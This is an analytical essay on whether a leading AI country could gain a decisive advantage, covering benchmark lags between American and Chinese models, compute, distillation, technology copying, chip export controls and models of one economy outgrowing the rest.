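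Benchmarks also have ceilings, which can make a lead look smaller than it is. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that Chinese models were only 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. A month later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 28% below the 65 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

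Neither percentage translates directly into months. Near the top of a test, even a large difference in ability changes the score very little. Suppose the better model's odds of solving a task are always the same multiple of the other model's, as in the statistical method behind Epoch's index. Two models that score 99% and 97% on an easy test could then score 60% and 33% on a hard one. Stanford's finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart has the same problem. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) describes that gap as near parity.

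Developers can also tune a model to do well on benchmarks that they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private benchmarks, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months could be seven or eight. But private testing may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside providers, which may run them badly.

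The measured lag also depends on the testing software. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that CAISI and Epoch run each model in a simple loop with a fixed budget for coding tasks. Customers use the same models inside elaborate programs such as Claude Code, which developers trained the models to use. The lag could be longer or shorter when the models run in those programs.

Some followers may also score higher because they train their models on the outputs of the leader's stronger ones, a practice called distillation. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. A follower that does rely on it would fall further behind if the leader cut off access, so its current lag understates how far behind it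 would be on its own.

### Computing power

A follower can match a leader's models with far fewer chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, and that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10^24 to train V4 Pro eight months later. If CAISI is right that the two models are about equally capable, DeepSeek needed about a seventh of the computing power.

General improvement in software accounts for some of that. If efficiency doubles every four to nine months, as the recent trend suggests, eight months of progress would cut the computing power needed by a factor of two to four. The rest could come from better engineering at DeepSeek, distillation, or errors in the estimates. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

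More training compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. Epoch's estimate, also speculative, is that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, almost eight times its estimate for GPT-5. But Grok 4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5. Six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the training compute.

A country's total computing power probably matters more for gaining a decisive advantage than what it spends on training one model, because chips used for training can also run experiments and AI workers. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in March 2025 and China about 15%. These shares are rough, because the data covered only 10% to 20% of the total, and they are more than a year old.

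The American lead looks larger when measured by spending. The Next Web (2026) cites a 23-to-1 ratio between American and Chinese spending on AI but cautions that the gap may be smaller than this suggests. Private investment figures, for instance, leave out Chinese government spending.

The location of chips is also an imperfect guide to who uses them. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the United States recently tightened its rules to stop them. Each company's share is even harder to establish, because a laboratory may rent most of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their work in data centres owned by larger companies.

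If the United States has five times China's computing power, it could run five times as many copies of equally capable AI even if China's software lag fell to zero. A seven-month software lag would multiply this advantage by between 1.7 and 3.4, giving the United States roughly 9 to 17 times as much AI labour of the same quality. This assumes that software gains reduce the computing power needed to run AI by the same factor as the computing power needed to train it.

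The absolute difference can also grow very quickly. The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, when a company opens a centre as large as the one the leader opened seven months earlier, the leader will already have one twice as big.

### Are the gaps widening?

The available comparisons point in different directions.

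| Gap | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's index | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Open and closed models, UK AISI's hacking tests | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |
| American and Chinese models, LiveBench | 15% (early 2026) | 3% (October 2026) |

CAISI, by contrast, believes the United States is pulling away from China, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady gap in the spring of 2026. In October, a newer estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. This is near the top of AISI's range, but Epoch used different tests, so the estimate does not show that the gap has grown since July.

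The most recent figures look worse for China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that by late November nearly every leading Western laboratory was ahead of the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis had changed its methods a few weeks earlier, which lowered the Chinese scores somewhat. Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. The article suggests that the lag could reach nine months if American companies also succeed in preventing distillation.

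Today's leads are not good evidence about what would happen in a faster takeoff. Epoch's top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024, so by this measure the leads have been observed during rapid but constant progress. We therefore can't yet tell from them how much of a leader's progress comes from its own secret research.

### What three to seven months is worth

The table converts lags of three and seven months into capability ratios, using the recent doubling times for software efficiency. It assumes that growth is exponential, that the lag stays the same, and that the faster pace has already lasted for the whole lag.

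| Pace of progress | Software doubling time | Ratio for a 3-month lag | Ratio for a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 9 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Recent pace | 4 months | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Three times faster | 3 months | 2 | 5 |
| Three times faster | 1.3 months | 5 | 38 |
| Five times faster | 1.8 months | 3 | 15 |
| Five times faster | 0.8 months | 13 | 430 |

Epoch's index implies a similar gap today. Cunningham and colleagues equate each doubling of software efficiency with 4.5 points, so an 8-point gap equals 1.8 doublings, or a factor of 3.4. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which only summarizes other research, reports that the length of hacking task the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that the open-weight model GLM-5 was also 5.7 months behind. The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about twice as long.

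A twofold or threefold lead in software is far from a decisive advantage today, especially when the runner-up has its own chips, factories and nuclear weapons, but a 38-fold or 430-fold lead might be enough.

A lag that stays at a few months is therefore consistent with both forecasts. People who expect a multipolar world can point out that rivals have kept up despite rapid progress and American export controls. The lag doesn't have to grow for those who expect one actor to dominate to be right, because they expect each month of lead to become more valuable.

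The capability gap would distinguish the two forecasts better than the time gap. At today's pace, a seven-month lag corresponds to about 8 points on Epoch's index. If progress became three times faster and the lag stayed at seven months, the gap would be about 24 points, the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

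## Can rivals copy the leader fast enough to keep up?

AI companies that trail the leader can read its papers, study its products, hire its staff or steal its secrets, which helps explain why they are often only a few months behind. Whether they could stay that close once AI does the research depends on how fast copying becomes. If the leader's research speeds up 100-fold and copying doesn't, followers will be copying things that are already obsolete.

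### Papers and announcements

In September 2024, OpenAI announced the reasoning model o1. OpenAI hid most of the model's reasoning but published a graph showing that o1 did better when it spent more computing power on an answer. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made reasoning models much easier to reproduce. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and publicly described how it had trained the model.

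DeepSeek probably did more than copy in those four months. It had a preview of its model online by November, so it may well have been working on similar ideas before OpenAI's announcement. But every company in the field learned from the announcement that the approach was worth pursuing.

Automated research could make such clues more useful. A company with thousands of automated researchers could test hundreds of guesses about how a rival got its results, while human staff would have time for only a few. But the leader could also give away fewer clues, because it has to tell customers about the models it sells but not about those it uses only for its own research.

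### Training on a rival's outputs

Selling access to an AI model reveals more to rivals than announcing it does, because they can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models in 16 million exchanges, and attributes 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

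NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their AI development. It alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, released in July 2026, partly on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, which was then about a month old.

The agencies list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out after R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later updates, but that can't explain how it caught up with o1 so quickly.

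People also disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. All these sources have an interest in the answer, and so does Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports controls on chip exports.

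Distillation works best for transferring particular skills. Reuters describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them to make 10,750 training examples, and used these to improve one of Alibaba's models. They warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs. According to Reuters, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

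If AI ran both companies, the follower's AI could choose better questions to ask the leader's model, and the leader's AI could get better at spotting suspicious customers. The American agencies already recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Martindale (2026) suggests in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies may be able to stop direct campaigns fairly easily, but will find it harder to stop rivals from buying records of other customers' conversations.

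A follower can distill only the models it can access. If the leader keeps its best model private, as Kokotajlo expects, distillation could keep the follower from falling hopelessly behind, but it wouldn't close the gap.

### Taking products apart

Forethought doubts that a country could stop others from getting a few of its chips, phones or robots and taking them apart. But owning a product is very different from being able to make it. Chinese companies have had Nvidia's chips for years, yet 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that China still couldn't keep up in AI without American hardware.

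Copying a product saves less work than one might expect. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long.

Countries have caught up by adopting foreign technology. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's output per person rose from a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about two-thirds in 1973. American companies helped by selling licences, including one for the transistor to the company that became Sony. Japan also had time to catch up because American output per person was growing by only about 2.5% a year.

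Would countries adopt technology faster if it improved faster? Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, examines how long poorer countries have taken to adopt new technologies. Slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast adopters, and mobile phones about eight years after. In his model, a country automates a task once machines there can do it more cheaply than people. A poorer country's lag behind the richest ones is then

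D = h × log₂(W)

Here h is the time it takes for the cost of machines to halve, and W is how many times more expensive machines are, relative to labour, in the poorer country. If W is 10, the lag is about ten years when costs halve every three years, but only 13 months when they halve every four months.

In this example, progress becomes nine times as fast and the lag becomes a ninth as long, so the poorer country stays the same number of halvings behind. Latham-Proença warns that the lag might shrink by less if a country lacks electricity, skills or foreign currency, or if richer countries buy most of the available machines.

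AI could help a follower work out how a product was made, but the follower would still need the tools to make it. In the 2025 discussion of Forethought's essay, Davidson thought even a company with superhuman AI would need many months to reproduce the factories of ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. The same obstacle would slow a follower trying to copy the leader's factories.

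### Hiring and spying

From 1718, Britain banned skilled workers from taking their trades abroad, and from 1774 it banned exports of textile machinery. Merchants in Rhode Island nevertheless acquired spinning machines based on the British inventor Richard Arkwright's design, but couldn't get them to work properly. In 1789 they found Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill and emigrated despite the ban. By the end of 1790 he had machines running, 19 years after Arkwright founded his first water-powered mill.

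The merchants had needed someone who knew how to build and run the machines. Britain began allowing skilled workers to emigrate in 1824 and lifted its remaining restrictions on machinery exports in 1843, long after other countries had industries of their own.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test in July 1945. The bomb was a close copy of the American design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described in detail to the Soviets. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but the country still had to find uranium and build the reactors and factories to make plutonium, which took most of the four years.

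Kokotajlo expects these channels to nearly close once AI does the research. Few people, if any, would understand the leader's most important secrets, so rivals would have almost nobody to hire or recruit as a spy. He thinks the leader could stop its AIs from leaking far more easily than a company can stop thousands of employees. He also expects the leader to be much harder to hack because its AI would be better. Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline but thinks most technology spreads in other ways, especially through sales and publications.

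Automation also creates a new danger for the leader, because a thief could copy its entire research staff at once. A trained AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without understanding how it works. In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. Such a theft would briefly eliminate the leader's advantage in AI software. But if the leader's software then doubled in efficiency every month, its best model would be 64 times as efficient as the stolen one after six months.

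### Does copying happen at human speed?

Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about copying in the same 2025 discussion. Kokotajlo imagined China going through an intelligence explosion, with its technology and economy advancing at 100 times the normal speed. American engineers could buy a new Chinese product, take it apart and work out how to make their own version. But this would take them about as long as it does now, and by then China would have moved on. He also expected many of the products to be impossible for people to understand, and others to be too difficult to manufacture.

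Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying. Someone who copies a product starts with extra information, such as the product itself and whatever its maker has published. If AI can design something from scratch 100 times faster, it should also be able to copy it at least 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo meant people competing against superintelligent AI, while Davidson assumed the follower would have powerful AI too. Kokotajlo then agreed that if countries such as Germany, France and Brazil had their own superintelligent workforces, copying might be almost 100 times faster. Davidson agreed that a follower with much weaker AI might copy too slowly. If takeoff were as fast as in *AI 2027*, Davidson found it "pretty plausible" that Germany couldn't catch up using Chinese AI that was six months behind.

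They therefore agree that the speed of copying depends on the copier's AI, but they still disagree about how good that AI would be while the leader is ahead.

The table shows how much this matters if people need a year to copy a product without AI and the leader is advancing at 100 times the old pace.

| How much AI speeds up the follower's copying | Time to copy the product | Leader's progress in that time, in years at the old pace |
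|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12 months | 100 years |
| 5 times | 2.4 months | 20 years |
| 20 times | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 times | 4 days | 1 year |

Kokotajlo suggested using the research speeds in *AI 2027* as a rough guide to copying speeds. When the leader reaches 100 times the normal speed, a project three months behind is at about 20 times and a project six months behind is at a little under 5 times. The project six months behind would take more than two months to copy a product, and by then the leader would have improved that product by the equivalent of 20 years of work at normal speed.

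If copying takes 70% as long as inventing, as Mansfield's figures suggest, a follower has to work at 70% of the leader's speed to copy each product in the time the leader takes to invent the next one. A follower working at 5% of the leader's speed could keep up only if clues from the leader saved it 95% of the work. Distillation might save that much when the follower is copying a particular AI skill, but savings that large seem much less likely when it is copying a new kind of factory.

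The historical cases can't settle the dispute. The time rivals took to copy the leader fell from 19 years for cotton spinning to four years for the atomic bomb and four months for reasoning models, which fits Davidson's view that copying can speed up along with invention. But these are only three cases, and in each of them the copiers were about as capable as the inventors and could think about as fast.

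### Where a follower could get better AI

A follower's own AI might be good enough for it to keep up by copying if the takeoff is slower than in *AI 2027*. If research sped up over three years instead of nine months, a follower six months behind would still work at more than a third of the leader's speed. To keep up, it would need copying to save it a little under two-thirds of the work, which is more than Mansfield found on average but not implausible for software.

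The follower might also buy AI from the leading country. Davidson's answer depends on how many companies there are and who owns the inventions:

- If two American AI companies are level with each other, both will want foreign customers. German companies could probably buy AI good enough to help them copy American technology.
- If a single American company sells AI to other American companies, and those companies own the inventions they make with it, the AI company has little reason to protect them. It can earn more by selling to their German competitors too.
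- If a single American company makes both the AI and the inventions, it has a strong reason to forbid customers from using its AI to copy them.

A follower could wait for the leader's software progress to slow. The follower's AI should then become about as good as the leader's. Davidson thinks this could leave time to catch up if robots and factories take many more years to transform the economy. Kokotajlo expects the industrial explosion to overlap with the software one, so the leader would already have far better factories and weapons by the time the follower's AI caught up. He also expects the leader to use its months of superior AI to slow its rivals down.

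Kokotajlo's argument is stronger if the takeoff is short and very fast and the leader keeps its best AI to itself. Davidson's is stronger if the takeoff lasts years or rivals can buy AI that is nearly as good as the best.

### Chip controls

The United States already tries to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips. Chinese companies can still learn American ideas, but the restrictions limit what they can do with them. 80,000 Hours estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so even with a perfect copy of the best American model, China could run far fewer AI workers.

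Distillation weakens chip controls by letting Chinese companies get more out of the chips they have. But Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too.

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the restrictions by renting American chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving such companies must also identify their end users.

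A limit of 750 chips would be a serious obstacle to training a leading model. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take about a year to do the 9.7 × 10^24 operations that Epoch estimates DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. But a company could still run AI workers on smaller groups of chips rented in several unconnected data centres, because the workers don't all need to be in one place.

American policy on chip exports has varied. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain advanced chips to China. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China can total up to half the amount sold for use in the United States, so China could receive up to a third of the two countries' combined supply of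 that chip.

### Why a blockade is hard to maintain

A country that wanted to stop technology from spreading would have to persuade or force its own companies to give up sales. Suppose ten American companies have similar AI, and each could earn $10 billion a year by selling it abroad. If all ten refuse, the United States may keep its lead for longer. But if one sells, foreign rivals can learn from its AI, and the other nine have given up $90 billion a year for very little. Each company therefore has a reason to sell, whether or not the others do.

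AI companies face a similar problem in defending against distillation. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and spread its requests over several cloud platforms. A network blocked by one company can switch to another company's model. Anthropic concludes that "no company can solve this alone", and the American agencies want AI companies and cloud providers to share information about suspicious users.

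Only a government could make all of its companies observe a blockade, but governments have competing interests too. ANI's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations* reports that the Treasury and State Departments pushed for the November rule while the Commerce Department resisted it. Commerce is now responsible for enforcing the rule.

President Trump is also reluctant to stop Nvidia from selling its products. Days after the rule came out, he said he might let the company sell its current Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when it has newer ones, according to JawaPos' *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (2026). If chips keep improving at their current pace, China would then be about a generation behind. In a fast takeoff, that wait could be far too long.

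The target of a blockade can also retaliate. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures against the November rule. China could restrict rare earth exports or let a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States take effect again.

Forethought expects that stopping the technology from spreading would take a large government effort, and that many Americans would object to cutting off friendly democracies and making everyone poorer. It considers a joint effort by the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries more likely, since that could build on existing chip controls. A small group that had seized power might also be able to stop the spread if obedient AIs ran the government and much of the economy.

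Kokotajlo doubts that the leader would need such a blockade, because rivals with much weaker AI couldn't copy its technology in time. A blockade would matter most if rivals had AI nearly as good as the leader's. But those rivals would also be better at getting around it, and foreign competitors could more easily take the sales that the leader's companies gave up.

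## Can one economy outgrow all the others combined?

The United States produces about eight times as much as the United Kingdom. If both economies grew at the same percentage rate, the ratio would still be eight to one in a hundred years. When all economies grow at the same rate, each country's share of world output stays the same, however fast they grow.

Larger economies would gain a greater share of world output if they grew faster than smaller ones. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that this could happen after AGI, when an economy can turn extra output into extra workers, who then produce more output. The largest economy would then grow fastest and might eventually produce over 99% of the world's output. Most economists doubt that growth will accelerate like this.

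### How the larger economy pulls away

Davidson illustrates the argument with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

An economy that starts with output Y₀ always grows at an annual rate of k times its current output.

Suppose the world consists of two blocs that share nothing. One produces 60 and the other 40, and k is 1/1200. The larger bloc initially grows at 60/1200, or 5% a year, and the smaller at 3.3%.

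| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share | Time until the larger bloc next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 10 years |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 5 years |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% | 2.5 years |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 1 year |
| 19.5 | 2,400 | 114 | 95% | 3 months |

The smaller bloc stays exactly ten years behind the larger one. In year 10, for example, it produces 60, the amount the larger bloc produced at the start.

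A ten-year lead is far longer than the few months that separate the leading AI developers because it comes from having a larger economy, not better AI. In a similar example from Forethought, a country whose output is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. If output eventually doubled every two years, 14 years would be seven doublings, and the leader would produce 128 times as much. At that pace, a country with a six-month lead would produce only about 1.2 times as much.

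The equation gives the larger bloc infinite output in year 20, so limits to energy, land or technology would have to stop the acceleration before then.

But the larger bloc could still come to dominate if growth stopped accelerating and continued at a constant rate. If output could never double in less than two years, each bloc would speed up until it reached that pace and then grow exponentially. Once both had reached it, the larger bloc would be five doublings ahead and would produce 97% of the total. If the limit were five years instead, the larger bloc would end up with 80%. If growth later stopped, the smaller bloc would catch up, unless the larger bloc had found a way to make its lead permanent.

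### Why half of world output matters

The two blocs in the example are self-contained, but real countries trade. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, the growth of each depends on their combined output. Davidson concludes that larger trading blocs would grow faster, whatever the size of the countries in them.

A country that produces a quarter of the world's output would therefore fall behind if it isolated itself. With the same k as before, an isolated United States producing 25 would initially grow at 2.1% a year, while the rest of the world, producing 75 and trading freely, would grow at 6.3%. After 15 years, the American share of world output would fall to 3%.

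To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. It could still trade with the others. Because it could outgrow them without trade, it would be in a strong bargaining position and could refuse any deal that threatened its growing share. This assumes that it could manage without foreign suppliers at a tolerable cost.

A country with a quarter of world output can't make that threat, because it would fall behind if it stopped trading. Davidson therefore doubts that it could bargain its way to more than half of world output. The natural deal would leave everyone's share about the same. He adds that the United States hasn't traded its way to a majority in the past hundred years. Its highest share, as estimated in Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), was 27% in 1950, when much of Europe and Asia was still recovering from the Second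 World War.

The threshold of half depends on two simplifications. One is that the rest of the world acts as a single bloc. If the world is instead split into four blocs that don't trade with each other, producing 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of world output, the largest grows fastest from the start even without a majority. In the equation, its share reaches two-thirds by year 38. A leader could therefore benefit from dividing its rivals.

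The other simplification is that everyone gets the same AI at the same time. If better AI made the leader's k twice as high as everyone else's, the leader would need only a third of world output to outgrow the rest. With a quarter, its k would have to be more than three times as high.

A group of allies might already produce half of world output. Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of the total, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These shares add up to 50.5%, so the group would lose its majority if any one member left.

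Those shares use market exchange rates. Economists also compare countries at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the same goods being cheaper in poorer countries. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion at market exchange rates and $210 trillion at purchasing power parity. The United States produced about $31 trillion, which is 26% of the first total and 15% of the second. At purchasing power parity, the allies together have well under half of world output.

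Neither measure is clearly better. Market exchange rates better indicate what a country can buy from others, including chips and machine tools. Purchasing power parity is closer to the physical volume of what a country produces, which matters more if it plans to rely on its own factories.

### Did Britain do something similar?

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output by itself because it leads in AI. His precedent is Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States already produces a quarter of world output, so its share can't rise eightfold. Davidson instead applies the increase to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. If that ratio rose from 1 to 3 today to 8 to 3, the United States would produce over 70% of world output. The same calculation would raise China's share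 from about 20%, by his estimate, to two-thirds.

However, the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output took much longer than the Industrial Revolution. Maddison estimates that the share was 1.1% in 1500, 1.8% in 1600, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870. The first water-powered cotton mill came more than halfway through those 370 years. The table applies Britain's increases over different periods to each of the United States' two current shares.

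| Period | Increase in British output relative to the rest of the world | American share after the same increase, from 25% | American share after the same increase, from 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1870 | 8.6 times | 74% | 60% |
| 1700–1870 | 3.3 times | 53% | 37% |
| 1820–1870 | 1.8 times | 38% | 24% |

If we use the years usually associated with industrialisation, the analogy gives the United States barely more than half of world output on the more favourable measure and well under half on the other. The early figures are also rough. Maddison warns that the documentation before 1820 is weaker and involves more conjecture. According to Bolt, a later update of his work found that his method of comparing countries still gives the most plausible results. Records from 1500 are still missing, however, and the method can't replace them.

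About half of Britain's rise came from population. Its share of the world's people nearly tripled between 1500 and 1870, and so did its output per person relative to the world average. This slightly strengthens the analogy with an automated economy, because such an economy could add robots much faster than Britain added people.

Britain also never came close to outgrowing the rest of the world. Even together with India, it produced only about 21% of world output in 1870, and its own share then began to fall. Broadberry finds in *British Economic Growth and Development* that British output per person grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. Other countries had begun to emulate its Industrial Revolution by the late 19th century, and the United States had overtaken it in income per person by the early 20th.

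The same data don't fit well with the idea that larger economies grow faster. China produced a third of the world's output in 1820, more than six times as much as Britain, but its share had fallen to 4.5% by 1950. Davidson's argument applies only after AGI, when more output can buy more labour, so China's decline doesn't refute it. Still, in the last great acceleration of economic growth, an economy's size mattered much less than whether it had the new technology and could use it.

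### How long a head start would it take?

A more direct approach is to calculate how long a country would have to grow faster than the others to reach half of world output. If American output doubled every year while the rest of the world kept growing at 3%, the United States would go from 25% of world output to half in about one year and eight months. Starting from 15%, it would take more than two and a half years.

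Those periods are short, but they are longer than today's leads in AI. If other countries began to grow just as fast after six months, the American share of world output would rise only from 25% to 32%. To reach half in six months, the United States would have to double its output in less than four months, a speculative rate for physical industry. The head start in growth could last longer than the lead in AI if other countries lacked chips or electricity, or if the leader stopped them from getting advanced AI. Davidson considers a majority more likely in that case.

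Trade might also put much of the new output in other countries. AI that can design robots still needs factories to build them, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI systems to direct workers in German factories, for example, because both sides would profit. The robots would then be made in Germany, and so would many of the next generation. American companies might keep most of the profits or gradually buy the factories, but the output would still count as German, and the German government could tax it.

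The current AI boom shows signs of this. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that AI investment is supporting American growth, but large imports offset the benefit. The International Monetary Fund raised its forecasts especially for countries that supply AI hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

The American share of the world economy isn't rising towards half yet. The IMF expects the United States to grow by 2.3% in 2026 and the world by 3.1%, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). It also assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate. These forecasts describe an economy in which people still do most of the work, so they are a poor guide to growth under full automation.

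### Who would be excluded next?

Members of a bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might fear being outgrown in turn. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that nobody be excluded.

He gives four reasons why the fear might not stop them:

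- People might take the risk anyway, as those who stage coups do, even though a coup makes the next one more likely.
- A shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold the bloc together. Its members could reasonably expect that no smaller group would find an equally strong reason to exclude the rest.
- New technology might let countries make binding promises not to split.
- If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop one half of the economy from breaking away from the other.

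Davidson finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing. The reply about government is strong as long as the state controls whoever owns the AI and the robots. If it doesn't, those owners might outgrow their own country. Ideology seems less dependable, since a country can stop being a democracy within a few years.

Looking ahead can also protect a small bloc. Suppose only three countries remain, producing 18, 17 and 16. Any two could exclude the third, but the larger of the two could then outgrow its partner. The smaller one therefore has no reason to help exclude the third, and all three are safe. Five similar countries would be less secure, because three of them could exclude the other two, knowing that a group of three is stable. So the fear of setting a precedent might preserve some coalitions, but it wouldn't reliably prevent a majority from excluding a minority.

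### What happens if ideas spread

A larger economy doesn't grow at a higher rate just because it has more factories. If 60 factories and their robots can build another 60 in a year, 40 can build another 40, and both economies double. But a larger economy can grow at a higher rate because it can do more research and use each new idea in all its factories at no extra cost.

That advantage depends on the larger bloc keeping its ideas to itself. Suppose the blocs of 60 and 40 share every idea and don't duplicate each other's research. Each bloc's growth rate then depends on their combined output of 100, so both start growing at 100/1200, or 8.3% a year. Their growth still accelerates, but always at the same rate for both, so the split stays at 60 to 40.

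Sharing also makes both blocs richer. In year 10 the larger one would produce 360, compared with 120 if it had kept its ideas to itself. A country that wants to outgrow the world therefore has to give up a lot of output to increase its share. It might recover the loss later if it ended up with most of a very large world economy, but isolation might leave the whole world with less advanced technology.

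Real countries would share some of their ideas. Suppose each bloc can use a fraction φ of the other's ideas, so that its growth rate is k times the sum of its own output and φ times the other bloc's output. The difference between the two growth rates is then k(1 − φ) times the difference in output. The table shows how much the larger bloc would have to grow before it produced 90% of the total.

| Share of the other bloc's ideas that each can use | Growth needed for the larger bloc to reach 90% |
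|---|---|
| None | 16-fold |
| A quarter | 56-fold |
| Half | About 700-fold |
| Three-quarters | About 1.2 million-fold |
| All | It never does |

If half of all ideas spread, the larger bloc might still reach 90% before the economy reached the limits of the Earth's energy supply, which would allow energy use to grow roughly a thousandfold. If three-quarters spread, the economy would reach those limits long before the bloc reached 90%. The leader can therefore let some of its technology spread, but not most of it. It would do better than the table shows if it could learn from others without letting them learn from it.

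In principle, the leader could sell its ideas and still outgrow everyone else, if it charged enough to make up for the growth that each sale gives its rivals. But as Davidson points out, such sales are usually between companies. A German company that buys an American technology pays only for its own use of it, even though the rest of Germany learns from it too. The American government would have to ban these sales or somehow collect payment for that wider benefit.

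Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it had more than half of world output (alone or with allies), accepted lower output in the short term, and was united enough to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether the United States or an American-led bloc could get past 90% of world output, mainly because he doesn't know how hard it would be to contain the technology. He also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

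No actor meets all these conditions today. The United States and its allies have about half of world output at market exchange rates, but more than 30 governments would have to agree on what to withhold and from whom, and then make their companies comply. A single government could enforce such a policy more easily, but neither the United States nor China has close to half of world output. If the allies succeeded, the dominant power would be an alliance whose members could still check one another, unless one of them then outgrew the rest.

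## Would full automation free the leading economy from trade?

Davidson's argument that a large economy could outgrow the others treats output as a single quantity. Real economies need chips, machine tools, copper and thousands of other goods, and no country makes all of them. A leader with more than half of world output still couldn't outgrow the others alone if it needed Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its chips. Full automation might end that dependence, because an economy whose AI and robots can do every job could in principle make everything at home. Whether it would give up trade depends on why countries trade and how much they gain from it.

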